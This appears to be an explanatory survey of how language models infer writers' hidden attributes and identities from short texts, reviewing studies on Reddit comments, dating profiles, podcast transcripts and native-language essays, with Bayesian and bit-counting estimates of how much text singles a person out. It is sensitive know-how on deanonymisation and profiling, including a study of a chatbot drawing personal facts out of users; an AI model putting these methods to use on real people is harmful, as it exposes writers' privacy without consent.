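# Inferring Hidden Attributes from Short Texts: How Language Models' Ability Changes Across Generations

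## What it means to infer a hidden attribute from a short text

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. These models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can often infer things about a writer that the text does not state, such as a rough age, a home country, a line of work, a political leaning, and sometimes a name. Statisticians were already counting words to study disputed authorship in the 1960s, and later researchers built specialized programs to guess a writer's sex or age. A current model can make such inferences without special training, often from a single paragraph.

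A *hidden attribute* is a fact about a text's writer that the text does not state. *Sparse evidence* is a small amount of text, from one sentence to a few thousand words, with no other information about the writer. Here is an invented example:

> Meal deal's gone up to £3.85, it was three quid when I started the PhD. Missed the tram as well. Supervisor wants the chapter by Friday and the gels are still coming out the wrong colour.

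"Quid" and "meal deal" (a supermarket's fixed-price sandwich, snack and drink) suggest Britain. The spelling "colour" is weaker evidence, since Australians, Indians and most Canadians use it too, but it makes an American unlikely. "Supervisor" also makes an American unlikely, since American students more often write "advisor". Only a few British cities have trams, so Manchester, Sheffield and Edinburgh become more likely and Bristol less likely. A reader who has followed the price of supermarket lunches can roughly date the message. The rise from £3 also implies that the writer is some way into the degree, so the middle or late twenties is a fair guess for their age. The gels suggest a molecular biology lab. The message contains almost no evidence of the writer's sex.

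All of this could be wrong. A former nurse of forty-five who went back to university could have typed every word.

### Reading, inferring, recognising and looking up

The writer says outright that they are doing a PhD, so a model that answers "a doctoral student" is only repeating that fact. Britain, the tram city and the writer's age are inferences, because the reader has to use general knowledge about what different kinds of people write.

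Recognition differs from inference because it depends on *exposure*, meaning how much writing by or about a person was in the model's training data. Suppose the writer of the message also kept a popular blog, and the training data contained years of it. The model might match the message's style and subject to the blog and name the writer. It could then add the writer's age and home town from memory, without inferring either from the message. In The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* (2026), the journalist Kelsey Piper reported that Claude Opus 4.7, a model from Anthropic, named Piper as the author of text that Piper had never published, some of it from high school. Although those drafts were new to the model, its training data presumably included Piper's published journalism.

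A model needs tools to look someone up. With a search engine, it can search for a phrase or compare accounts on different sites, so its success depends on what is on the web as well as on what it can infer from the text.

These four things are easy to mix up in a test. To exclude lookup, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, gave models a single text and no web access, tools, candidate lists or writing samples. But in an early run through a coding application, the account holder's email address slipped into the model's input, and the model quoted it while attributing a text the account holder had written. Its answer therefore came partly from plain reading. The researchers switched to a cleaner connection for nearly all their tests. Some of the texts also contained stated clues. Of 1,559 published peer reviews (reports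 in which researchers judge a colleague's paper), 106 cited the reviewer's own work, and 82 of those included the reviewer's name in the citation. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer of 80% of the self-citing reviews and 17% of the others.

One of their examples combines reading, inference and recognition in a single answer. A reviewer for the journal *Nature Sustainability* wrote of being "primarily a wellbeing researcher", so the model could read the reviewer's field directly from the text. It inferred a British education or workplace, and perhaps a first language other than English, from UK spelling and faintly non-native syntax. It then correctly named the reviewer, one of the few specialists who fit, with 27% confidence. This recognition required some prior knowledge of who the specialists were.

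### Why next-word prediction rewards a model of the writer

Developers do not have to teach language models to profile people. In training, the model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next *token* (a word or piece of a word). Training then adjusts the model so that the token that actually followed becomes more probable. The usual measure of error is log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability the model gave to that token.

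Suppose a text breaks off at "it cost me five". Suppose also that half the writers in the training data are British, that British writers continue with "quid" 40% of the time, and that nobody else ever does. A model that ignores the writer can do no better than 20% for "quid", an error of 2.3 bits when "quid" is what follows. A model that has picked up from earlier spellings that the writer is 95% likely to be British gives it 38%, an error of 1.4 bits. The general rule is a weighted sum over kinds of writer:

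P(next word | text so far) = Σ P(next word | kind of writer, text so far) × P(kind of writer | text so far)

The last factor is a guess about who is writing. If different kinds of writers say different things next, a model that gets the left-hand side right must in effect be making this guess, even if it does not compute it as a separate step.

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, tested this on an imaginary encyclopedia. A-authors believe one set of statements, B-authors another, and O-authors everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each unsigned article consists of ten statements by one author. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 such articles. A simple linear readout of the network's internal state at the fifth token identified the kind of author with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for A-authors, it produced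 A-type statements 89% of the time.

The 98% is weaker evidence that the network had formed a belief about the author than it first appears. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, re-examined four influential studies that had read information out of models' internal states, including one on users' demographics. Some of the claims held up, but the input text alone largely explained others. In the encyclopedia, too, the opening statements of an A-author visibly differ from those of a B-author, so a readout might succeed even if the network had formed nothing like a belief about the author. The 89% is stronger evidence, because there the internal state changed what the network wrote. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, add evidence from transformers, the type of network behind current language models. After training only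 on next-token prediction, these networks carried a running estimate of the hidden state of the process generating their input.

Inferring a writer's hidden attributes probably improves prediction of real text only slightly per word. In *Exploring the Value of Personalized Word Embeddings*, Welch, Kummerfeld and colleagues (2020) fitted a model's representations of words to individual writers and cut its perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error, by 4.7%, or about 0.07 bits per word. But this gain is available throughout the training data, and it ties prediction closely to attribution, since the same personalised model could also be used to tell authors apart. Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025) showed the same link more simply in *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*. They trained a separate small model from scratch on each author's works, and each model predicted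 unseen text by its own author better than text by others.

Experiments with labelled training data give more mixed results. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports that putting a document's web address in front of it during training sped training up by as much as 33%, and *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports prepending content type, language, domain and source for the same reason. But *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (Higuchi, Nishikawa and Kawata, 2025) points out that such labels have not consistently lowered the average next-token error. In its tests on artificial languages, the labels helped when the context was long enough for the model to infer the hidden properties anyway. A web address is also very different from a personal attribute, so these results support little more than the general idea that a text's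 origin is worth modelling.

Sometimes the next word a model has to predict is the writer's name. janus, a pseudonymous researcher, pasted a forum comment by the essayist Gwern into the base model of GPT-4 and added the words "comment by". A *base model* is one trained only to predict text, before its developer trains it to act as an assistant. The model gave 85% probability to the opening letters of "gwern" and 7% to a capital G. janus counts both as the right author, for a total of 92%.

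People who experiment with base models call this ability *truesight*. Gwern's *Quantifying Truesight With SAEs* (2025) describes it as inferring facts about whatever produced a text, especially the author's age, nationality, sex and, for people with a lot of public writing, identity. The essay *Truesight*, which proposes a benchmark for the ability, limits the word to properties that the text does not state and that a model predicts from the text alone, better than chance. People also use the word more loosely. Gwern's *‘truesight (stylometry)’ directory* includes posts that use it as a verb, as in "Claude-4.7-Opus Can Truesight Linch", and others about guessing where a photograph was taken. The word usually covers both inference and recognition, so it is a poor label for a measurement.

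### Combining cues with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule says how far a cue should move a guess. It is easiest to use with odds:

odds after the cue = odds before × P(cue | hypothesis true) / P(cue | hypothesis false)

The fraction at the end is the *likelihood ratio*. In this example, which uses made-up figures throughout, the hypothesis is that the writer of the meal-deal message is British, and the message appeared on a forum where one in ten writers is British.

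- Before any cue, the odds are 1 to 9, or 10%.
- 95% of British writers spell "colour" with a u, and 19% of the others do. The ratio is 5, and the odds become 5 to 9, or 36%.
- Among people who spell it that way, 3% of the British would write "quid" in a message like this, against 0.5% of the rest. The ratio is 6, and the odds become 30 to 9, or 77%.

The last step compares only people who write "colour". Across all non-British writers, the rate of "quid" is only about 0.1%, which would give a ratio of 30 and a final answer of 94%. That answer would be too high, because the non-British writers who say "quid" are mostly Irish and Australian and also write "colour", so the two cues overlap. Treating overlapping cues as independent produces overconfidence, and cues in real prose overlap very often.

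The starting odds matter just as much. If one writer in a hundred on a forum is British, the same two cues raise the probability that this writer is British to 23%.

### Bits, and how many it takes to single someone out

Multiplying likelihood ratios gets awkward over many cues, so it is easier to add their base-2 logarithms, which measure the evidence in bits. Each bit doubles the odds, so the two cues above, with a combined ratio of 30, provide 4.9 bits of evidence.

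A primer from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, gives a simpler formula for singling out a person. A fact that is true of a share p of all people gives −log₂(p) bits of information about who someone is. Being a Capricorn gives 3.58 bits, and having a birthday on 2 January gives 8.51. The number of bits depends on the answer as well as the question. By the primer's 2007 population figures, living in the Beverly Hills zip code 90210 (21,733 people) gives 18.2 bits, while living in 40203 in Louisville, Kentucky (452 people) gives 23.8. A fact adds less information when it overlaps with what the reader already knows. Being a Capricorn adds nothing if the reader knows the birthday, and 1.63 bits if the reader knows only that the birth month is December.

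*Open-world attribution* means naming a text's author with no list of candidates. Picking out one person among 8 billion takes log₂(8,000,000,000), or about 33 bits of information. *Closed-set attribution* means choosing the author from a given list. In one of their tests, Desai and colleagues gave a model the 3,672 names on the public reviewer list of ICML 2020, a machine learning conference. Choosing one of those names takes log₂(3,672), or about 12 bits. The list contributes less than the 21-bit difference, because knowing that the text is an anonymous review of a machine learning paper already rules out nearly everyone on Earth.

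At 33 bits, the break-even point, one stranger on average still fits the description as well as the true author does. Near-certainty takes several more bits. Hayes (2014), a science writer, did the calculation for American birth dates, zip codes and gender. If 300 million people were spread evenly over 30,000 zip codes and 36,500 birth dates, the three facts would carry about 31 bits, above the country's break-even point of 28, but only 87% of people would have a unique combination. Real people are not spread evenly, and an estimate from census data puts the share at a little over 60%. Hayes adds that without a complete register of the population, a match remains a matter of probability.

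The 4.7% gain that Welch and colleagues measured allows a rough estimate of how much text might supply that many bits. If a model fitted to the right writer predicts each word 0.07 bits better than a generic model, then each word provides on average 0.07 bits of evidence for that writer over a typical one. Twelve bits would take about 170 words, and 33 bits about 470. These are only order-of-magnitude estimates, because the gain comes from one older model. The calculation also assumes that somebody already has a good model of the writer, and for most people no such model exists.

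### Scoring the answers

A score means little without a *baseline*, the score reached without reading the text, for example by always guessing the most common answer. If 90% of the writers in a sample are native English speakers, a program that always answers "native speaker" scores 90%, so a model that reads every text and scores 80% does worse than the baseline. *Truesight* suggests two tougher comparisons, one with a traditional program that counts features of style and one with human readers under time pressure.

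*Top-1 accuracy* is the share of cases in which the model's first guess is right. *Top-3 accuracy* is the share in which the right answer is among its first three guesses. Top-3 accuracy is often more useful to someone who has time to check three candidates, but it is also easier to score well on by luck. On a list of ten cities, blind guessing scores 10% for top-1 and 30% for top-3.

Neither measure accounts for how confident the model was, but the *Brier score* does. It is the average squared gap between the probability the model stated and the outcome, counted as 1 if true and 0 if false, so lower is better. On two-way questions, a model that is right 86% of the time scores 0.12 if it always states 86% confidence and 0.14 if it always states 100%. Always stating 50% gives a score of 0.25. Some researchers sum the squared gaps over all the possible answers, which doubles these figures and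 makes the worst possible score 2 instead of 1, so readers need to know which version a paper uses.

*Calibration* is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A model can be accurate but badly calibrated, and its stated confidence can be too low as well as too high. Desai and colleagues found that when Claude Fable 5.2 guessed who wrote recent public texts, its stated confidence averaged 17%, but it was right 27% of the time.

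Accuracy scores for different attributes often appear side by side, even though random guessing is right far more often for some attributes than for others. Fable 5.2 scored 55% at naming the writers of 15,136 anonymous reviews by 3,342 people. Picking one of those people at random would be right 0.03% of the time, so the score is more than 1,800 times its baseline. A score of 86% at telling whether a writer is a man or a woman is higher, but it is only 1.7 times the 50% expected from guessing.

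Identifying one person among 3,672 is harder than answering a yes-or-no question about them, but it can be broken down into such questions. Twelve are enough, since 2¹² is 4,096. A model that got each question right 86% of the time, with independent errors, would get all twelve right only 16% of the time. To get all twelve right 55% of the time, it would need about 95% accuracy on each question.

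Correcting for the baseline does not settle which result is better either. Garg measures how far a result gets from a floor to a ceiling. With the baseline as the floor and a perfect score as the ceiling, 86% on the two-way question covers 72% of the distance and the naming result covers 55%, so the order reverses again. A perfect score may also be impossible, because some texts do not contain the answer, and the number of such texts is unknown.

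The two scores also test different abilities, because a model can guess the sex of someone it has never come across but can hardly name them. Fable 5.2 named none of the reviewers whose names it rated as wholly unfamiliar.

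## Inferring demographics and location

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) introduced the test that much of the later research on guessing a stranger's age, sex or home region builds on.

### Eight attributes from Reddit comments

Staab and colleagues used public Reddit comments from 2012 to early 2016. They kept those from 381 subreddits (topic forums) where people were likely to mention personal matters, such as forums for particular cities, professions, parents and students. They then built a set of 520 profiles with 5,814 comments by drawing at random from the roughly 1.6 million users who remained. Most profiles were shorter than 4,000 characters.

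Two of the researchers spent about a week reading the profiles and noting whatever they could work out about eight attributes: age, sex, location, place of birth, education, occupation, income and relationship status. For each answer they recorded how certain they were and how hard it had been to find, both on a scale from 1 to 5. The levels of difficulty were:

1. The writer states the fact, as in "I am 19 years old".
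2. The fact is obvious although the writer does not state it. Someone who mentions a wife is married.
3. Finding the fact takes some reasoning. Someone who finished high school five years ago is probably in their early twenties.
4. Finding it takes a web search, for example to learn which town has a particular road.
5. Finding it takes both a search and considerable reasoning, for example to work out a city from a street corner and a remark about a change in local law.

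Level 1 is plain reading, and the other levels involve inference.

The labellers could use a search engine and see which subreddit each comment came from, while the models had only the comments and their dates. The prompt described the model as an expert investigator playing a guessing game, and included instructions to reason step by step and give three guesses per attribute, best first.

OpenAI's GPT-4 did best of the nine models in the test. Its first guess matched 85.5% of the 1,066 labels that the researchers were at least "quite certain" about, and one of its three guesses matched 95.2%. Llama 2 7B, a small open model of the time, managed 51% with its first guess. GPT-4's results varied a good deal by attribute:

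| Attribute | Profiles with a usable label | GPT-4's first guess right | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 279 | 97.8% | two options |
| Place of birth | 41 | 92.7% | free text |
| Relationship status | 165 | 91.5% | four options |
| Location | 232 | 86.2% | free text |
| Age | 120 | 78.3% | a number (within five years) or a range |
| Occupation | 74 | 71.6% | free text |
| Education | 115 | 67.8% | six options |
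| Income | 40 | 62.5% | five bands |

Sex, location and relationship status make up 63% of the labels, so they raise the average. If all eight attributes counted equally, the average would be 81%. The low score for income is partly due to confusion between neighbouring categories. GPT-4 tended to rank "low income" above "no income", and with two guesses it reached 87%.

### How the choice of labels affects the 85%

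The 85% figure covers only facts that a person had already found. Eight attributes for 520 people make 4,160 possible answers, and the researchers had usable labels for 26% of them and did not score the rest. The selection probably began earlier, because the guidelines told labellers to put together profiles that contained personal information, which presumably excluded users who revealed none.

GPT-4's score does not depend much on the facts that writers stated outright. This matters because the researchers rated 74% of all their labels as level 1 or 2 in difficulty, so the labels that survived may have been too easy. For the five attributes with a breakdown by difficulty (location, age, occupation, place of birth and income), GPT-4 matched 85% of the labels at level 1, 78% at levels 2 and 3, 84% at level 4 and 69% at level 5. Leaving out level 1 lowers its score on these attributes only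 from 81% to 78%.

The missing labels matter much more. Only 279 of the 520 profiles had a usable label for sex. If GPT-4 did no better than a coin flip on the other 241, its accuracy over all 520 would be 76% instead of 98%. If it could not locate any of the users whose location the labellers failed to find, it would have located 38% of users instead of 86%. These figures are only illustrative, since nobody knows the answers for the unlabelled users. GPT-4 might also have inferred some facts that the labellers missed, which the test doesn't count. The 85% therefore measures agreement with a careful human reader on facts that the reader could find. GPT-4's accuracy on a random Reddit user would almost certainly be lower.

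The labels are also guesses, because no Reddit user confirmed them. A second labeller went over about a quarter of the data and agreed with the first on 222 of 246 answers, and GPT-4's first guess matched 92.7% of those. That is reassuring, but two people can share a false assumption, and a model trained on human writing can reproduce it. In another experiment in the same paper, a GPT-4 chatbot tried to draw personal facts out of invented users, also played by GPT-4. Over 224 conversations, it guessed location, age and sex correctly 59% of the time. In one conversation, for example, it took shovelling snow off a driveway as a hint that the user was a man. That guess was correct, but a labeller with the same stereotype would accept it even if it were wrong.

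Staab and colleagues also ran a test that mostly avoids these problems. They used tweets from PAN, a series of text-analysis competitions, which had published 100 tweets per person from equal numbers of men and women whose sex was on record. GPT-4 classified 90.2% of 1,900 people correctly. The best specialised program in the 2018 competition had reached 82.2%, on a different sample. GPT-4's 90%, against a baseline of 50%, is a better guide to its ability to infer sex than its 98% on Reddit.

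Another experiment helps explain where the correct guesses come from. A commercial anonymiser blanked out every name, place, date, age and organisation it could detect. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from 86% to 55%. Across the five attributes, accuracy on facts that writers had stated outright dropped from 85% to 44%, while accuracy on the hardest labels dropped only from 69% to 62%. The anonymiser could remove a city's name more easily than a description of living there.

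The second experiment used census records instead of written text. GPT-4 received a few facts, such as income, job and district, about each of 1,000 foreign-born people in New York and had to guess another. It did almost as well at guessing sex, income and place of birth as classifiers trained on the remaining census records. A model with this kind of knowledge can use one guess to make the next. For example, once it has worked out a writer's job and city, it can make a fair guess at their income.

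### Dating profiles and student essays

In 2024, AI safety researchers ran a smaller test in which the writers had supplied the true answers. They used 2012 profiles from OKCupid, a dating site that encouraged members to write short essays. They gave GPT-3.5-turbo, a cheaper OpenAI model than GPT-4, about 300 words by each person and a question such as whether the author was male or female, then recorded the probability the model gave to each answer. Their baseline used only how common each answer was in the sample. The Brier scores here run from 0 (best) to 2.

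| Attribute | Baseline accuracy | GPT-3.5 accuracy | Baseline Brier | GPT-3.5 Brier | GPT-3.5 Brier after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 50.4% | 86% | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Sexuality | 93.0% | 67% | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| College education | 55.6% | 79% | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Ethnicity | 60.2% | 82% | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Age (up to 30, or over) | 53.2% | 66% | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
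| Average | 62.5% | 76% | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.24 |

The model clearly beat the baseline on gender, education and ethnicity. It did much worse on sexuality than a program that always answers "straight", because it wrongly classed many straight people as gay or bisexual. It was right about age more often than the baseline but had a slightly worse Brier score, which means it was too confident when it was wrong.

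The last column shows the results after the researchers adjusted the model's probabilities to fit how often it was right. The adjustment hardly changed accuracy, which was 70% for sexuality and 67% for age, and the new Brier scores for those two are hard to reconcile with these accuracies. A wrong first guess scores at least 0.5 on this scale, so being wrong 30% of the time adds 0.15 to the average even if every wrong guess was nearly tied with the right answer. A score of 0.18 leaves only 0.03 for the error on correct guesses and any extra error from wrong guesses that weren't near ties.

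The researchers checked for two other ways the model could have got the answers. When they removed profiles with words that revealed the author's gender, accuracy on gender fell only from 90% to 88%. Because the profiles were from 2012 and might have been in the training data, they also tested the model on student essays too recent to have been included, and accuracy on gender fell to 80%. That drop may have nothing to do with memorization, since the students were writing on set topics and people on a dating site are describing themselves. If boys and girls wrote about equal numbers of the essays, 80% is still far above chance.

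Models' accuracy at inferring a writer's sex is 98% on Reddit labels that a person could guess, 90% on tweets, and 80% on school essays. The models and kinds of text differ, so these gaps can't be attributed to any one cause. But accuracy is lower when the text has less to do with the writer's own life and when the test doesn't select for people who are easy to guess.

### Invented Reddit users

Staab and colleagues could not publish their Reddit profiles without exposing the people in them, so nobody else could repeat the test. *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference* (Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues, 2024) replaced those people with invented ones. GPT-4 wrote 300 profiles, each covering the same eight attributes and describing how such a person would probably write. Language models playing these people then talked to each other in 103 imitation Reddit threads, instructed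 to reflect their profiles strongly without stating them. The resulting dataset, SynthPAI, contains 7,823 comments averaging 106 characters. A human reader checked which facts could be inferred from the comments, and the dataset keeps the 1,110 answers that matched the invented profiles.

Other researchers can now compare methods on the same public data. The true answer is known for every character, which also allows a rough check on human labelling. Before the filtering, the human reader's answers matched the profiles 83% of the time. If the labels in the original Reddit study were equally fallible, about one in six would be wrong.

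Forty people who tried to tell the comments from genuine Reddit comments were right only 51.9% of the time. As on the real profiles, GPT-4 did better on sex (93%) than on income (67%), and it scored 76% overall. Across 18 models, scores were about ten points lower than on the real profiles, but the models ranked in the same order. Yukhymenko and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to real people sometimes stating their age, income and location in a single post.

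SynthPAI cannot show how much real people reveal, because GPT-4 generated the comments to fit characters with a given age and job, and the model under test has to recover those attributes. In one comment, a character who has turned thirty remarks that "folks respected me driving them around more", and the correct answer for occupation is taxi driver. But the comment could come from a parent with a large car, and real taxi drivers might never write anything like it. A model can score well on such items by making the same associations as GPT-4, whether or not they hold for real people. The realism test does not resolve this problem, because the judges could not check whether a comment suited its supposed author.

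SynthPAI also keeps the main weakness of the original study, since it scores only facts that a human could infer. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that SynthPAI's characters also have fewer and much shorter posts than real Reddit users.

### Tracing a guess back to particular posts

*GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) again studied real people, using 208 Reddit users from the PANDORA collection. PANDORA takes each person's age and sex from the short tag that some users display next to their name. The researchers deleted comments in which users directly stated their age or sex, so a correct answer had to come from other clues. GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, made all the guesses.

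GraphProfiler saves each post as a separate file. The model extracts people, places, jobs, habits and the relationships between them from the posts. These form a graph that links each item to its post. To guess a user's age, the model searches the graph for relevant items and cites the ones that support its answer. The researchers can then follow the citations back to the original posts.

This did not make the guesses more accurate. Among the 143 users for whom every method produced an answer, GraphProfiler was right 85.3% of the time, while a simple prompt in the style of Staab and colleagues was right 94.8% of the time. GraphProfiler's advantage is that it shows which posts contain the clues. It cited a median of 2.6% of a user's posts for age and 3.1% for sex, or about a dozen posts given the average of 450 comments per user.

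To test whether the cited posts mattered, Khan and colleagues took 30 users whose attributes GraphProfiler had guessed correctly, deleted the cited posts and ran it again. It was still right 73% of the time, compared with 88% after they deleted the same number of random posts. The clues are therefore concentrated in a few posts, but most users leave enough clues elsewhere that deleting those posts does not hide their attributes. GPT-4o was right 52% of the time when it saw only the cited posts and 7.5% of the time when it saw only random posts. Random guessing would get sex right about half the time, so the 7.5% suggests that the model mostly declined to guess when it had too little evidence.

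A history of 450 comments gives a model much more evidence than a single paragraph, so these scores are a poor guide to how well it would do with one paragraph. The scoring is also more lenient than in the earlier studies. It accepts an age range that contains the true age and, for location, the correct country in place of a city. GPT-4o's score of 88.7% on SynthPAI with the simple prompt therefore does not show that it is better at inferring attributes than GPT-4, which scored 76%.

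### Transcribed speech, and why age is difficult

Tsaprazlis, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *SPARC*, tested a model on transcripts of more than 12,500 podcast speakers. The model saw about 200 words from one speaker and 20 utterances from another, then scored how likely the two were to share a sex, an age group or an accent. The main measure is the *equal error rate*, the error rate at the cutoff where the model wrongly accepts mismatched pairs as often as it wrongly rejects matched ones. Guessing gives 50%.

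When the two samples came from different episodes, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini had an error rate of 27% for accent, 38% for sex and 46% for age group. When they came from the same episode, so the model could not rely on a shared topic, the rates rose to 35%, 44% and 50%. The accent test was crude, separating only North American speakers from everyone else.

An error rate of 38% for sex looks poor beside the earlier results, but comparing two people is harder than classifying one. If a model is right about each speaker with probability *a*, and its errors are independent, it judges the pair correctly when it is right about both or wrong about both:

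P(pair correct) = a² + (1 − a)²

Judging 62% of pairs correctly corresponds to an *a* of about 75%. This is a little below the 80% for student essays, though GPT-5-mini is a small model.

The labels are another weak point, since other programs had inferred them from the sound of the speakers' voices. In a sample of recordings, human listeners agreed with those programs 98% of the time on sex and 88% on accent, but only 64% on age. Some of the failure on age may therefore be due to errors in the labels.

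Other evidence suggests that writing style is a poor guide to age. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models and found that several confused how formally someone writes with who the writer is, so a teenager who writes formally can pass for an adult. Three of the six scored at or below chance. GPT-4's 78% accuracy for age on Reddit probably owes more to content than to style, because people there mention exams, children and retirement. Guesses within five years also counted as correct.

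The amount of text also matters. Tsaprazlis and colleagues measured this on a related task, deciding whether two samples came from the same speaker. Cutting the first sample from 200 words to 50 raised GPT-5-mini's error rate from 28.5% to 35%.

### Location

Some clues to location are very precise. Staab and colleagues give the example of a commuter who complains about always getting stuck at an intersection "waiting for a hook turn". GPT-4 answered Melbourne, the city best known for hook turns, in which drivers turn right from the left-hand lane. In another example, a commenter mentions a discount ticket for one transit zone and a trip to Stanley Park, which together point to Vancouver. The currency of a price suggests a country, and a local fare or product can narrow it to a city.

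Dialect usually points to a broader area. One example from the same researchers contains the particles "la" and "leh" and the word "kaypoh", meaning a busybody, which all suggest Singapore or Malaysia. Singapore is small enough that dialect can nearly identify a city, but British or Australian spelling leaves tens of millions of possible writers.

Studies that seem to measure dialect often measure topic. *Language, Place, and Social Media* (2026) describes a 2022 test in which Dunn and Wong trained simple classifiers to distinguish tweets from Australia, Canada, Ireland and New Zealand. The most useful words were mostly names of places, organisations and public figures, such as "canada" and "trudeau". Tweets without such names would be harder to place. But in earlier work by Dunn, grammatical constructions distinguished national varieties of English more reliably than individual words did.

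Language models have learned a lot of regional vocabulary, but more for some regions than others. *Evaluating Geographic Lexical Knowledge in Large Language Models Across 21 Spanish-Speaking Countries* (2026) tested ten models on 934 items, such as which word for "car" people use in each country. Results differed between countries, and several models shared some of these differences. Locating a writer takes more than regional vocabulary, but a model that has learned less of a country's vocabulary will probably be worse at recognising people from there.

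A location score means more when the answer has to be precise. Staab and colleagues required the most exact place the labeller could find, often a city, and did not accept "Canada" for "Vancouver". GPT-4's score of 86% is impressive by that standard, but it covers only the 232 users whose location a person could work out. GPT-4 scored 80% on SynthPAI.

Researchers who need a location for every user tend to predict broader areas. *The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)* (2026), which labels Reddit users with statistical classifiers instead of a language model, assigns only a US state or a world region and uses the label "unknown" when the evidence is weak. Few Reddit posts mention a location. Reddit's users are also concentrated in English-speaking countries and a few large states, which raises the baseline accuracy of simply guessing the most common locations.

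In casual tests, the model's input may already contain the answer. One user asked Claude to list everything it had received and found that the chat application had automatically added the user's approximate city.

*Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities of Vision Language Models* (2025) measures how well models guess where a photograph was taken, a separate task that relies on visual clues.

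### Native language

A writer's first language often leaves traces in their English. *Native Language Identification with Large Language Models* (Zhang and Salle, 2023) tested this on 1,100 essays from an English exam, 100 by native speakers of each of 11 languages. The essays are not freely available online, so they were probably not in the models' training data. Given a list of the 11 languages, GPT-4 identified the right one 91.7% of the time. Random guessing would score 9.1%, and the best earlier system, trained specially for the task, scored 89.0%. Without the list, GPT-4 scored 86.7%.

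GPT-3.5 scored 74.0% with the list. Its main error was misclassifying non-native writers as native English speakers. Without the list, it answered "English" for 126 essays, 97 of them by speakers of Hindi or Telugu. GPT-4 never made that mistake, but it confused Hindi with Telugu, possibly because speakers of both learn the English taught in Indian schools. It also confused Chinese, Japanese and Korean with one another. Even its wrong answers therefore often indicated which part of the world the writer came from.

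GPT-4's accuracy rose with text length up to about 1,250 characters, or a little over 200 words, and then levelled off. When given fewer than 100 characters, the models often refused to guess.

Many of GPT-4's explanations for its answers were plausible. For example, it attributed "related with" to Spanish, where *con* covers both "with" and "to", and missing articles to Chinese, which has none. Other explanations were nonsense. In one case, its evidence that the writer spoke German was that they had misspelled "interest" as "interest". The accuracy figures are better evidence of the model's ability than its explanations are.

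The essays came from learners at all levels, and many contain obvious errors. People who write English fluently leave fewer traces of their native language, so the 91.7% figure does not apply to them. Native language also indicates location only roughly, since Spanish is the main language of about twenty countries and many people live far from where they grew up.

Newer models may recognize a text's author, which can interfere with tests of whether they can infer attributes from the writing. When one blogger gave Claude Opus 4.7 three paragraphs and asked only for the writer's native language, the model named the blogger.

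### How people compare

The people who labelled the Reddit profiles cannot serve as a fair comparison for GPT-4, because their answers were the answer key and no model could outscore them. The study does show that GPT-4 was faster and cheaper. The labelling took 112 hours of work, while GPT-4 went through the same profiles in under half an hour for about $20.

In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) tested whether ordinary people notice when a text reveals something about its writer. They showed 240 people in the United States four snippets each from SynthPAI. According to the dataset, a model could infer exactly one of eight attributes from each snippet. Participants rated how likely a language model was to infer each attribute, on a five-point scale, and got credit if they chose "likely" or "very likely" for the right one. They did not have to guess the writer's actual age or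 job.

Participants earned credit 48% of the time on average, compared with 40% for random answers. They did best on location and relationship status, at more than 60%, and worst on occupation, at 21%. Eight per cent noticed the revealing attribute in all four snippets, compared with about 3% expected by chance. Fourteen per cent missed all four, almost exactly the rate expected by chance.

Flaws in the snippets may explain some of these misses. The taxi driver's comment was a snippet with occupation as its only official answer, although it begins by mentioning the writer's thirtieth birthday. Participants most often picked age for snippets about occupation, and for that comment, at least, age was a sensible answer.

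The participants then learned which attribute each snippet revealed and tried to rewrite the text to hide it. They succeeded 28% of the time, as judged by a model that tried to infer the attribute again. ChatGPT, with the same information, succeeded 50% of the time. Many people changed the wording but left the clue in place. Given a comment about how an MBA had helped the writer's career, one participant successfully hid the attribute by replacing "MBA" with "my degree", while another deleted "career-wise" but kept "MBA".

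## Inferring beliefs and personality

Researchers can in principle check a writer's age or home town, but no record exists of how extraverted someone is or what they think about gun control. They instead compare a model's guess with the person's answers to a questionnaire, which are noisy and can change. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) examines 49 survey questions that 2,057 people answered twice. It found that 39% of the variation in how far people's answers lay from the average answer was noise that did not carry over between the two occasions. A model could therefore match someone's first answer and miss the second with no change in its ability to infer beliefs or personality.

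Most research on personality uses the *Big Five*, five traits that psychologists measure on separate scales: openness (curiosity and imagination), conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and feel low). People rate how well statements such as "is outgoing, sociable" describe them, and their score for each trait is the average of its ratings. Researchers usually report the correlation, *r*, between these self-reported scores and the scores a model infers from the text. It is 1 if the two sets of scores would plot as a rising straight line, and about 0 if the model guesses without reading the text.

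### Facebook posts and GPT-4

*Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (Peters and Matz, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on status updates from 1,000 Facebook users who had filled in a 100-item questionnaire between 2007 and 2012. The researchers gave each model a person's latest 200 updates, about 3,400 words in all, in batches of 20. The models rated the writer from 1 to 5 on each trait, and the researchers averaged the ratings. The average correlation with the self-reports was .27 for GPT-3.5 and .31 for GPT-4, or .29 overall. GPT-4 was slightly ahead on every trait, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

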